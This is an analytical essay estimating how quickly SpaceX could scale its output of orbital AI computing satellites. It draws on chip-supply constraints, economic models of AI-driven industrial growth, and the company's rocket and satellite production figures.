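Chips are the largest remaining gap. SpaceX buys all its AI processors by individual purchase order and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. In an earlier version of the filing, quoted in The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs*, SpaceX said only that it had no such contracts with many of those suppliers.

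In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX would share with Tesla. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026) reported a plan for 100,000 wafers a month at first, rising to a million, with about 80% of the output going to space. By the wafer estimate above, the first stage would supply chips for less than 40 of the 100 gigawatts a year that SpaceX wants to put in orbit, and for even less if some of the wafers are used for memory.

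The published costs vary widely.

- Yu (2026), in *Inside Terafab*, put the investment at $16.8 billion.
- Tom's Hardware reported $20 billion.
- Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) gives $55 billion, and possibly as much as $119 billion, from an application SpaceX made in May to Grimes County, Texas.

The cost figures may cover different stages. The county's is the most plausible for a plant making 100,000 wafers a month, since a common industry estimate for one half that size is about $28 billion. At that rate, capacity for a million wafers a month would cost around $560 billion, 27 times SpaceX's total capital spending in 2025.

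Terafab would still depend on other companies. The finest layers of a chip need extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, at about 50 a year. If each wafer passes through one 20 times and a machine handles 80,000 passes a month, the first stage would need 25 machines and the full plan 250, or five years of ASML's output at the current rate. SpaceX also needs a partner that knows how to make such chips. Intel joined in April, and Musk confirmed on 3 October that he was talking to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to the June filing, neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project, Terafab may fail, and SpaceX will in any case keep buying a significant share of its chips from other suppliers.

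Work on the Texas site was under way by October. TSMC, with decades of experience, took more than three and a half years to get its first Arizona plant from the start of construction to volume production. At the same pace, Terafab would reach volume production in about 2030, two years after SpaceX hopes to launch its first AI satellites. The early satellites will therefore almost certainly carry chips bought from another company.

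## How researchers estimate growth after AI automates industry

Researchers have published several estimates of how fast output could double in an industrial explosion, once AI and robots do all the work in factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses three short calculations. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses government tables of what American industries buy from each other. Both estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year, compared with decades for today's economy.

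### A one-time gain from human workers

Forethought expects AI to raise output before there are many robots. AI systems would watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time, and plan the work of whole factories. Forethought estimates the total gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
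| Better-run firms | 3 | top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | office workers whom AI replaces take physical jobs |

The product is 12, which the note rounds to 10, or about 3.3 doublings. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

The factor of three for firms is the most doubtful. Binder examined a similar question in part three of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In US statistics, a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one, and he thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, a gain of roughly 15%. Replacing 3 with 1.15 cuts the total from 12 to between four and five. Doubling the number of manual workers also helps only if they have machines to work with, and steelworks and chemical plants already run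 day and night.

### Dividing capital by yearly output

The second calculation asks how long today's factories would need to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of buildings and machines / value added per year.

Value added is a factory's sales minus what it pays for parts and materials. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, which gives 2.1 years. (Forethought prints both sums in billions and the formula upside down, but neither slip affects the result.)

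The note then adjusts its two-year estimate. Building a factory often takes more than a year, and the calculation leaves out wages, so the true time should be longer. But automated factories could run day and night, which the authors think matters more. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to "roughly 1 year or less".

The division makes two simplifications that partly cancel. It assumes new machines sit idle until the whole stock has been copied. If they start work immediately, the doubling time is 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. It also ignores wear. If 7% of the machines wear out each year, the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years.

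A larger problem is that manufacturers buy electricity, ore and buildings from other industries, which would have to grow too. Much of what manufacturers make now is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories.

### How soon a robot earns back its price

Forethought's third calculation imagines a humanoid robot that can do any manual job.

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
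2. The robot works day and night, which triples its output, and AI makes it twice as productive as the average worker. It therefore does $240,000 of work a year.
3. Such robots cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, so take $100,000.
4. Dividing $100,000 by $240,000 gives 0.42 years, or five months.

Binder estimates six weeks. He assumes a robot that does work of nearly the same value, about $263,000 a year at $30 an hour, but costs only $30,000. The two estimates therefore differ almost entirely because of the assumed price of the robot.

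Forethought's researchers think five months is too short a doubling time, for two reasons. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to pay for new factories in one year, so the factory cost per robot would be ten times higher. Building quickly also costs more, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks.

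They argue that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. Over two years, a robot would earn six times as much as in five months, while factory costs would be only five times higher. Two years is actually 4.8 times five months, so the margin is thinner than these figures suggest, although the factory is only part of a robot's price. Replacing the engineers and managers behind each robot with AI might halve the cost, which would bring the estimated doubling time back to about a year.

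The note rightly gives this method less weight than the capital calculation. A payback time shows whether a robot is worth buying at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. Millions of robots would make labor less scarce and lower wages, so later robots would take longer to pay for themselves.

The note's main text estimates that the first doubling of robots would take around a year, but the end of its appendix says "a few years". The note describes itself as a rough research note and points out that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

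### When growth speeds up

If robots become half as expensive to make, the same output buys twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. How soon that happens depends on how quickly costs fall as production rises. Forethought found studies in which halving costs took 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and about three in the economy as a whole. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. Forethought settles on one to five doublings.

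The next table starts from a doubling time of one year and shows how long a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would then take.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| growth rate never rises | 10 |

Falling costs save only 2.5 of the ten years at the slow end of the range, but eight at the fast end. The authors concede that any machine or building the robots depend on could hold back the rest if it gets cheaper more slowly than the robots do. Extended without limit, the pattern would also produce infinite output within a few years, so the note suggests a fastest possible doubling time of days or weeks, by analogy with populations of fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

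### Input-output growth

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to deal with the industries that the capital calculation leaves out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and the technical series uses 398 of them.

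The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the steps.

1. For each industry, find the materials and services it uses per dollar of output (a).
2. Find the buildings and machines it needs per dollar of yearly output (k), and the cost of replacing what wears out each year (d).
3. Replace the workers with robots and data centres. A $30,000 robot does the work of about four people, and a $425,000 server that of about 130.
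4. Assume that nobody consumes anything, so all output goes into new capacity, and find the fastest rate (g) at which every industry can grow together. John von Neumann, the mathematician, worked out how to do this.

With a single industry, the last step is simple:

g = (1 − a − d) / k.

Suppose a dollar of output uses 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement machines, and needs 80 cents of capital. That leaves 40 cents to reinvest, so the growth rate g is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year, and output doubles every 0.693/0.5 = 1.4 years. If people consumed 32 of those 40 cents, g would fall to 0.1 and output would double every seven years. Much of the difference between today's growth and Binder's estimate comes from how much output is consumed instead of reinvested. Today, building more factories would add little because there are no spare workers to staff them.

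With 398 industries, the calculation also has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. The table gives the series' growth rates as doubling times in months, and each row adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Factories run as now | Factories staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
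|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy cost twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Factories and machines take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder reports that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This figure seems to leave out delays, since it is twice the roughly ten months in the middle column before delays. With delays, the doubling time would be about 28 months, which is probably the fairer figure.

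He also claims that growth would not slow significantly if robots and chips cost ten times as much. But in his own series, this raises the doubling time with day-and-night staffing from 11 months to 18, which seems significant. Costs could be higher still, because the estimate of how much computing matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. In reply to a reader, he agreed that computing a thousand times more expensive could slow growth strongly, but he expected costs to fall quickly.

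The method gives similar results outside the United States. Across 18 rich countries, using coarser tables, the typical doubling time is about 1.3 years, and Germany's is 1.8.

The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates aren't fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the capital calculation, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and both rely on the same US statistics agency. A more independent estimate comes from an engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, who calculated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year. The time fell to five weeks if everything were a fifth of the size, but many products have to be full-sized, and ovens and motors don't speed up in the same way when shrunk.

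### Frozen methods and a slow start

Binder's estimate is too low in one respect because it uses 2017 methods, which companies designed around scarce, expensive workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices and other things that only people need, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that need less equipment. Historical tables show that American industry in 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as in 2017 if labour had been free. Together, the three changes reduce the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Removing offices is a safe assumption, but the other changes extrapolate far beyond measured conditions.

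Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth, and changing it takes years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest route from the present mix without letting consumption fall, using 71 broader industries. Machinery output doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries, so Binder treats them as the best measure of the whole economy's growth.

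| Case (factories staffed day and night) | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No delays, all growth reinvested | 2.4 years | 1.4 years later |
| Half-year delays, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |

With one-year delays and 30% of output saved, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save only a few months, because most are houses, shops and hospitals that people still use. Forethought's hope that existing factories will speed up the start therefore seems more reasonable for robots than for the economy as a whole.

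The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could produce 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. This is broadly consistent with Binder's model, which also assumes a surge in demand and has over 20 million robots in use after about four years.

### Tasks that robots can't do

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. One Nobel laureate estimated that it would add about 1% to US output over a decade. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes such forecasts as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise growth, while automating research alone might not. So the main disagreement is about whether automation will be complete.

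Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that incomplete automation may matter a great deal, because production is a chain of tasks and a few slow ones, which they call weak links, can hold back all the others. In their US data, automation helped mostly by moving tasks from people to machines, which they estimate improve faster than people by three percentage points a year or more. Their paper is a preliminary draft and its numbers will change.

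Binder answers that workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom robots replaced in the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before running short of people. This limit depends heavily on the share of tasks left to people. With one task in four, production could double only twice. The estimate also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining task, but they would need long training first for some tasks, such as inspecting turbine blades.

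A reader of the series raised a related worry about advanced chips, whose makers have long lead times and very complex factories. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside a broader industry. This is a weakness of the method, since a table that averages ASML's chip-printing machines with other machinery wouldn't show a shortage of them.

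### Raw materials, demand and politics

Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even much costlier ore has little effect on growth. Copper is the hardest major metal to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as people have mined so far. An economy ten times larger would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper instead of 0.5%, which would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper.

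Fuel is the bigger problem. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, expanding the economy fourfold would largely use up the world's oil. An all-electric economy with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double every 18 months rather than every 11 months. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time is probably longer than 18 months.

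Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all this output. Unmet demand is part of the answer, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. After that, growth at this speed would need another motive, such as an arms race.

Governments could also refuse to allow the robots. Binder thinks this would slow the process but not stop it, because a state or country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of nine counterarguments, judges most of them unlikely to be decisive. However, it lists regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions and concludes that high confidence in explosive growth isn't warranted. If output doubles every year, a three-year delay leaves it at an eighth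 of what it would have been on the same date.

Binder's employer, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had earlier listed another objection, that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. American wartime aircraft output doubled every 11 months for five years, which comes close to a counterexample, but it drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

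These calculations don't estimate how likely an industrial explosion is. They assume that AI and robots can do every job in production, and the tables contain no evidence on whether or when they will. The user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point, writing that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

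### Testing, approval and launch

None of these methods measures how long it takes to qualify a part for flight, test a finished spacecraft or launch it. Forethought's figures are for robots and average factories. The US input-output tables have separate lines for missiles and spacecraft, but they describe 2017, two years before the first Starlink launch, and they record what a test costs but not how long it takes. The fastest-growing economy in the calculation makes hardly any satellites, because satellites don't help to build factories.

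Delays do enter the calculation, but only for building and installing things. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains their effect with a simplified economy, which follows the formula

g = r × e^(−gL),

where r is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. If r is 1 a year, output doubles every eight months without delays and every 15 months with a one-year delay. Doubling r to 2 while keeping the delay shortens the 15 months only to ten. The faster the factories, the more the waiting matters.

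For an economy run by AI, the series assumes no regulatory delay. It also leaves out the years that buyers wait for aircraft and turbines, because it counts these as queues rather than building time. It keeps some physical minimums, such as the time concrete takes to set. The model has no equivalent of a 5,000-hour thruster test or the 787's 20 months of flight tests, and it omits launch pads, launch licences and the number of flights a rocket can make.

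## Projecting output after AI from today's figures

Projecting output requires combining the factory counts, which give quantities of space hardware but only a short record of growth, with the growth rate estimated for an automated economy. It also requires a target, and a natural choice is SpaceX's goal of launching a million tonnes of AI computing satellites, or about 100 gigawatts of computing, a year.

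### From 2,213 tonnes to a million

SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, and the goal is 452 times as much, or 8.8 doublings. By the end of March 2026 the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes in its whole history, so meeting the goal would mean launching 135 times that total in a single year.

SpaceX built roughly 2,760 tonnes of hardware that year, made up of 1,901 tonnes of its own payloads and 860 tonnes of new Falcon stages. It also launched 312 tonnes of customer payloads. Its launch total includes development cargo from test flights, although none of the Starship tests in 2025 reached orbit.

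The ratio of tonnes built to tonnes launched could change a lot by the time SpaceX reaches the goal. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching a million tonnes a year takes 10,000 Starship flights. If SpaceX lost the ship on every flight, it would have to build 1.2 million tonnes of ships a year, more than the mass of the satellites they carried. If both stages flew 20 times, the rockets would add only about 200,000 tonnes. The projection below uses tonnes launched for both today's output and future output, because switching measures between the two would show growth that came only from the switch.

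### Years needed at each growth rate

The calculation is

years = s + T × (log2(goal/baseline) − log2(gain)).

T is the doubling time, s is any delay before fast growth starts, and "gain" is any one-time jump in output. With no delay and no gain, the answer is 8.8 × T.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to a million tonnes | Years if a tenfold gain comes first | Years if the true baseline is half |
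|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | number of Starlink satellites | 35 | 22 | 39 |
| 2.2 years | tonnage of Starlink satellites | 19 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 months | automated economy that reinvests half its output | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 year | automated economy at full speed | 8.8 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 1 year, halving after every three doublings | same, with falling costs | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 5 months | time for a robot to earn back its price | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

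In the row with falling costs, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the remaining 2.8 take three months each, for a total of 5.2 years. The last row is an extreme case, because Forethought considers the five-month doubling time too short even for its own hypothetical robots.

A tenfold gain in output equals 3.3 doublings, which saves 13 years if output doubles every four years but only 17 months if it doubles every five months. SpaceX would probably gain less than tenfold, because Forethought's estimate includes a factor of three for bringing average firms up to the level of the best, and SpaceX is already among the best at making satellites and rockets. Without that factor, the gain is fourfold, or two doublings.

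The same column also gives the time to reach 100,000 tonnes a year with no one-time gain, because that is a tenth of the goal. SpaceX's smaller plan, for 10 gigawatts a year, needs about 100,000 tonnes a year.

A delay adds its full length whatever the doubling time, so it matters most when growth is fast. Binder expects electricity generation, one of the slower-growing industries, to take about four years to double after AI can do people's work, and another two years to double again. If space output followed the same path and then doubled every year, it would reach a million tonnes in 12.8 years, compared with 8.8 if it doubled every year from the start. With five-month doublings instead, the slow start more than doubles the time, from 3.7 years to 8.8.

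### The starting count matters less than the growth rate

If output doubles every year, starting from half the assumed baseline delays the goal by one year, whereas a doubling time of two years delays it by 8.8 years.

The uncertainty about the baseline is much smaller than a factor of two. Reaching the goal takes 9.0 doublings from SpaceX's own payloads alone (1,901 tonnes) or from the company's slower pace in 2026, and 8.6 from the whole world's launches in 2025 (about 2,600 tonnes). At one doubling a year, the choice of baseline moves the date by about five months.

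The date when fast growth begins matters more. Binder notes that nobody knows whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and space output will keep changing until then. If it arrives in 2035 and tonnage has doubled every 2.2 years since 2025, SpaceX will be launching about 52,000 tonnes a year by then, and yearly doublings from then on would bring it to a million in 2039. If tonnage has doubled only every four years, SpaceX will be launching about 12,500 tonnes a year in 2035 and would reach a million in 2041. If AI arrives in 2050, the 2.2-year trend would already have passed a million tonnes a year in 2044 without it. But that projection extends the trend for 19 years, and SpaceX's launches fell below it in 2026.

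### Satellites, engines and upper stages separately

Several production lines have to grow together, and the slowest determines when total output can reach a given level. Each therefore needs its own projection, which a single tonnage figure doesn't provide.

The starting rates are about 2,090 tonnes of satellites, 150 Raptors and five Starship upper stages a year. Starship's tonnage to orbit would be a poor baseline because the rocket is still ramping up. Its first orbital attempt came 18 years after SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026). By the start of December, Starship had carried perhaps 90 tonnes of satellites to orbit. Starting from that figure would require more than 13 doublings, the first few of which would only reflect the ramp-up.

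The next table gives the doublings each line needs to support 10,000 flights a year at 100 tonnes each. In the first case, each booster flies 20 times and SpaceX loses every ship.

| Production line | Ships fly once, boosters 20 times | Both stages fly 20 times | Both stages fly 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (tonnes) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Raptor engines | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Starship upper stages | 11.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

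If every production line doubles its output once a year and SpaceX can't reuse its ships, ship production is the limit and the goal takes 11 years. Once each ship flies more than about four times, satellites need more doublings than ships do, and the time falls to 8.9 years. Further reuse doesn't shorten it, because satellite production is then the limit. If flights keep carrying about 50 tonnes instead of 100, the engine and ship lines each need one more doubling, and ships have to fly about eight times before satellites become the limit.

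Satellite and ship production probably won't grow at the same speed, though. Satellites are largely electronics, which makers have often scaled up quickly, while a ship is a large welded structure with a heat shield. Ship output hasn't grown since 2023. If satellite output doubled every year, ship output doubled every 18 months, and each ship flew 20 times, ship output would take ten years to reach the required level and would again determine the date. If each ship flew 100 times, it would take six and a half years, and satellite output would determine the date.

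All of this assumes that SpaceX can get enough AI processors, launch pads and launch licences. The supply of processors is the most doubtful, since the goal requires several times the world's present output.

### The space industry's own trend

The projection depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster chooses. The most direct choice is the industry's own record, a doubling every two to four years, because it measures the actual product. That record already includes the time companies spent testing and redesigning satellites, waiting for licences and repairing launch pads, so the forecaster doesn't need an economic model to estimate it.

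But the record mostly reflects how much one company wanted to launch. SpaceX separates its own payloads from its customers'.

| Year | SpaceX's payloads (tonnes) | Customers' payloads (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,005 | 205 |
| 2024 | 1,418 | 282 |
| 2025 | 1,901 | 312 |
| Doubling time, 2023–2025 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |

SpaceX's own payloads grew much faster than those it launched for paying customers. The company decided to build Starlink, then to hold back while it changed rockets, so its total fell from 1,102 tonnes in the first half of 2025 to 1,041 in the first half of 2026. A trend shaped by such decisions is weak evidence of what factories could do if somebody wanted a hundred times more satellites. The record is also short. World mass to orbit doubled only about three and a half times between 2012 and 2025, and the goal needs 8.8 more doublings.

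The largest objection to extrapolating the space trend is that AI would change the conditions behind it. Skilled labour is a large part of a satellite's cost, and extrapolation assumes that this labour stays scarce. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to growth before AI can run factories, and a conservative one afterwards.

### The doubling time of an automated economy

The alternative is to assume that space output grows as fast as the whole automated economy, doubling about once a year. Satellite makers buy metal, chips, machine tools and electricity from other industries, so in the long run they can't outgrow their suppliers. This assumption also doesn't depend on one company's plans.

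However, the one-year doubling time is closer to an upper limit on growth than to a forecast, because it assumes that nobody consumes anything and leaves out flight tests, approvals and launches. Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one for an economy that gives up fossil fuels at today's production costs. If output doubled every two years, SpaceX would reach a million tonnes in almost 18 years, barely sooner than it would on Starlink's recent trend.

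Binder's fastest-growing economy also makes hardly any satellites, since they don't help build factories. Space output would double every year only if somebody kept spending the same share of a growing economy on it. Satellites that carry AI computers might be an exception, since their AI would help run the factories. That depends on whether computing is cheaper in orbit than on the ground.

### Capacity taken from cars and electronics

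The space hardware industry is so small that it could grow faster than the economy for some years by taking over capacity that now makes other things. Binder expects something similar for robots. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year while total output barely doubled.

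Today's carmakers couldn't build the full million tonnes of satellites a year as a sideline, even though that is less than 1% of the weight of the cars built in 2025. At Amazon's present 1,400 to 2,000 hours per tonne, the work would take 1.4 to 2 billion hours a year, about as many as all the world's car assembly plants use. At $2,300 per kilogram, the upper limit on Starlink's cost, the satellites would be worth $2.3 trillion, compared with a world car market of about $2.9 trillion.

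If 10% of the labour in car plants moved to satellites and was as productive as Amazon's, it could make about 100,000 tonnes a year, 5.5 doublings above the baseline. American aircraft output also doubled 5.5 times in the five years to 1944. If space output rose that much while the economy went through Binder's slow start, and then grew with the economy, it would reach a million tonnes in 8.8 years instead of 12.8. Diverting labour probably matters to a forecast mainly because it would in effect cancel the slow start.

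SpaceX's data centres are some evidence that a rich company can move this quickly. SpaceX says it brought its first cluster of about 100,000 AI processors online in 122 days, in the shell of an existing factory, while a new 100-megawatt data centre usually takes about two years. A later cluster of 110,000 processors took 64 days. But SpaceX filled those buildings with processors that Nvidia's suppliers were already making in quantity. Nobody makes satellites in such quantities, so a buyer could not divert existing output, and workers at a car plant would have to learn how to build and test satellites first.

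Space companies would also be bidding against other industries for robots and equipment. According to Forethought, the first capable robots will be so valuable for making more robots that they may initially specialise in that. Robot factories need the same machine tools, motors and electronics as satellite factories, and would probably earn more from them. In wartime, the government helped aircraft makers by ordering carmakers to stop building cars, but satellite makers wouldn't have that help.

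Diverted factories would also be of little use without rockets. Canales (2026) argues in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* that launch capacity already limits satellite networks more than money or radio spectrum does, and that the whole industry's schedule now depends on Starship. Amazon's 520 stored satellites support his argument. A car plant could make wiring and batteries for satellites fairly soon, but it would take much longer to make reusable rocket stages, and it can't supply launch pads.

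The most defensible central projection follows the space trend until AI can run factories, then uses a doubling time of one to two years. Diversion belongs in the fast case, for a forecaster who expects a government or a very rich company to prefer satellites to robots.

### SpaceX's own projections

Neither Forethought nor Binder projects tonnes to orbit, but Musk has done so several times, starting from SpaceX's current launches. On SpaceX's second-quarter investor call, he put Falcon's output at "roughly 2,500 tons a year" (SpaceX, 2026). He thought Starship would deliver well over a million, and "probably ultimately 10 million".

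His starting figure is about right. The 2025 figure of 2,213 tonnes equals 2,440 American short tons, so he may have used the smaller unit. Reaching ten million tonnes from there would take about 12 doublings, which is 12 years at one doubling a year or 27 years at one every 2.2 years.

The pace is the weak part of the plan. SpaceX aims for 10,000 launches a year within five or six years, which would carry a million tonnes a year at full loads. Tonnage would have to double every seven or eight months, faster than the estimates for a fully automated economy, and SpaceX would have to do it mostly with human workers. Moving from Falcon's average load of 13 tonnes to 100 tonnes on the larger rocket would provide almost three of the 8.8 doublings required, but satellite factories would still have to double their output nearly nine times in the same period.

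When SpaceX bought Musk's AI company in February 2026, he described launches every hour, or 8,760 a year, each carrying 200 tons. Universe Today quotes him as saying this would deliver "millions of tons to orbit and beyond per year".

| Load per flight | Tonnes a year from hourly launches | Status of the load |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 1.75 million | planned for later versions of Starship |
| 100 tonnes | 876,000 | design figure for the present version |
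| 44 tonnes | about 390,000 | estimated load on Flights 14 and 15 |

At one launch an hour, only the 200-tonne version would deliver more than a million tonnes a year, and even that would fall short of two million. Hourly launches would also be 15 times the 576 a year that SpaceX has asked to make from Texas and Florida combined.

TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* repeats Musk's calculation that a million tons at 100 kilowatts per ton provides 100 gigawatts of computing power. SpaceX's first design, the AI1 satellite, has a lower ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, according to the company's *Starmind* page, with a computing payload of 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. At 70 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts needs about 1.4 million tonnes a year, half a doubling more. The page doesn't specify whether the 70 refers to peak power. If it does, the average is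 only 56 kilowatts per ton, and the requirement rises to 1.8 million tonnes. Later designs may well provide more power per ton, as later Starlinks carried more data per kilogram, so a million tonnes could still be enough.

At 70 watts per kilogram, a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes. SpaceX would have to build around 670,000 of them a year, 180 times as many satellites as Redmond makes now. That is 7.5 doublings in the number of satellites. Tonnage would have to double more times than that, because each satellite would weigh almost four times as much as a current Starlink.

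The last step is to consider demand. SpaceX had installed 1.7 gigawatts of computing on the ground by the end of September 2026, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников*, so the goal means adding 59 times that amount every year. Musk predicted in February that space would be the cheapest place to produce AI computing within two to three years. Fortune (2026) reported that many other companies building data centres don't share this view. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he would be surprised if people moved from land to low orbit. Google, however, plans a prototype satellite for 2027.

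If Smith is right, SpaceX will have no reason to launch anywhere near a million tonnes. A Starlink network of 30,000 V3 satellites that each lasted five years would need about 10,000 tonnes of replacements a year. The mass SpaceX launched in 2025 would have to double only 2.2 times to reach that, which would take about five years at Starlink's past rate of growth.
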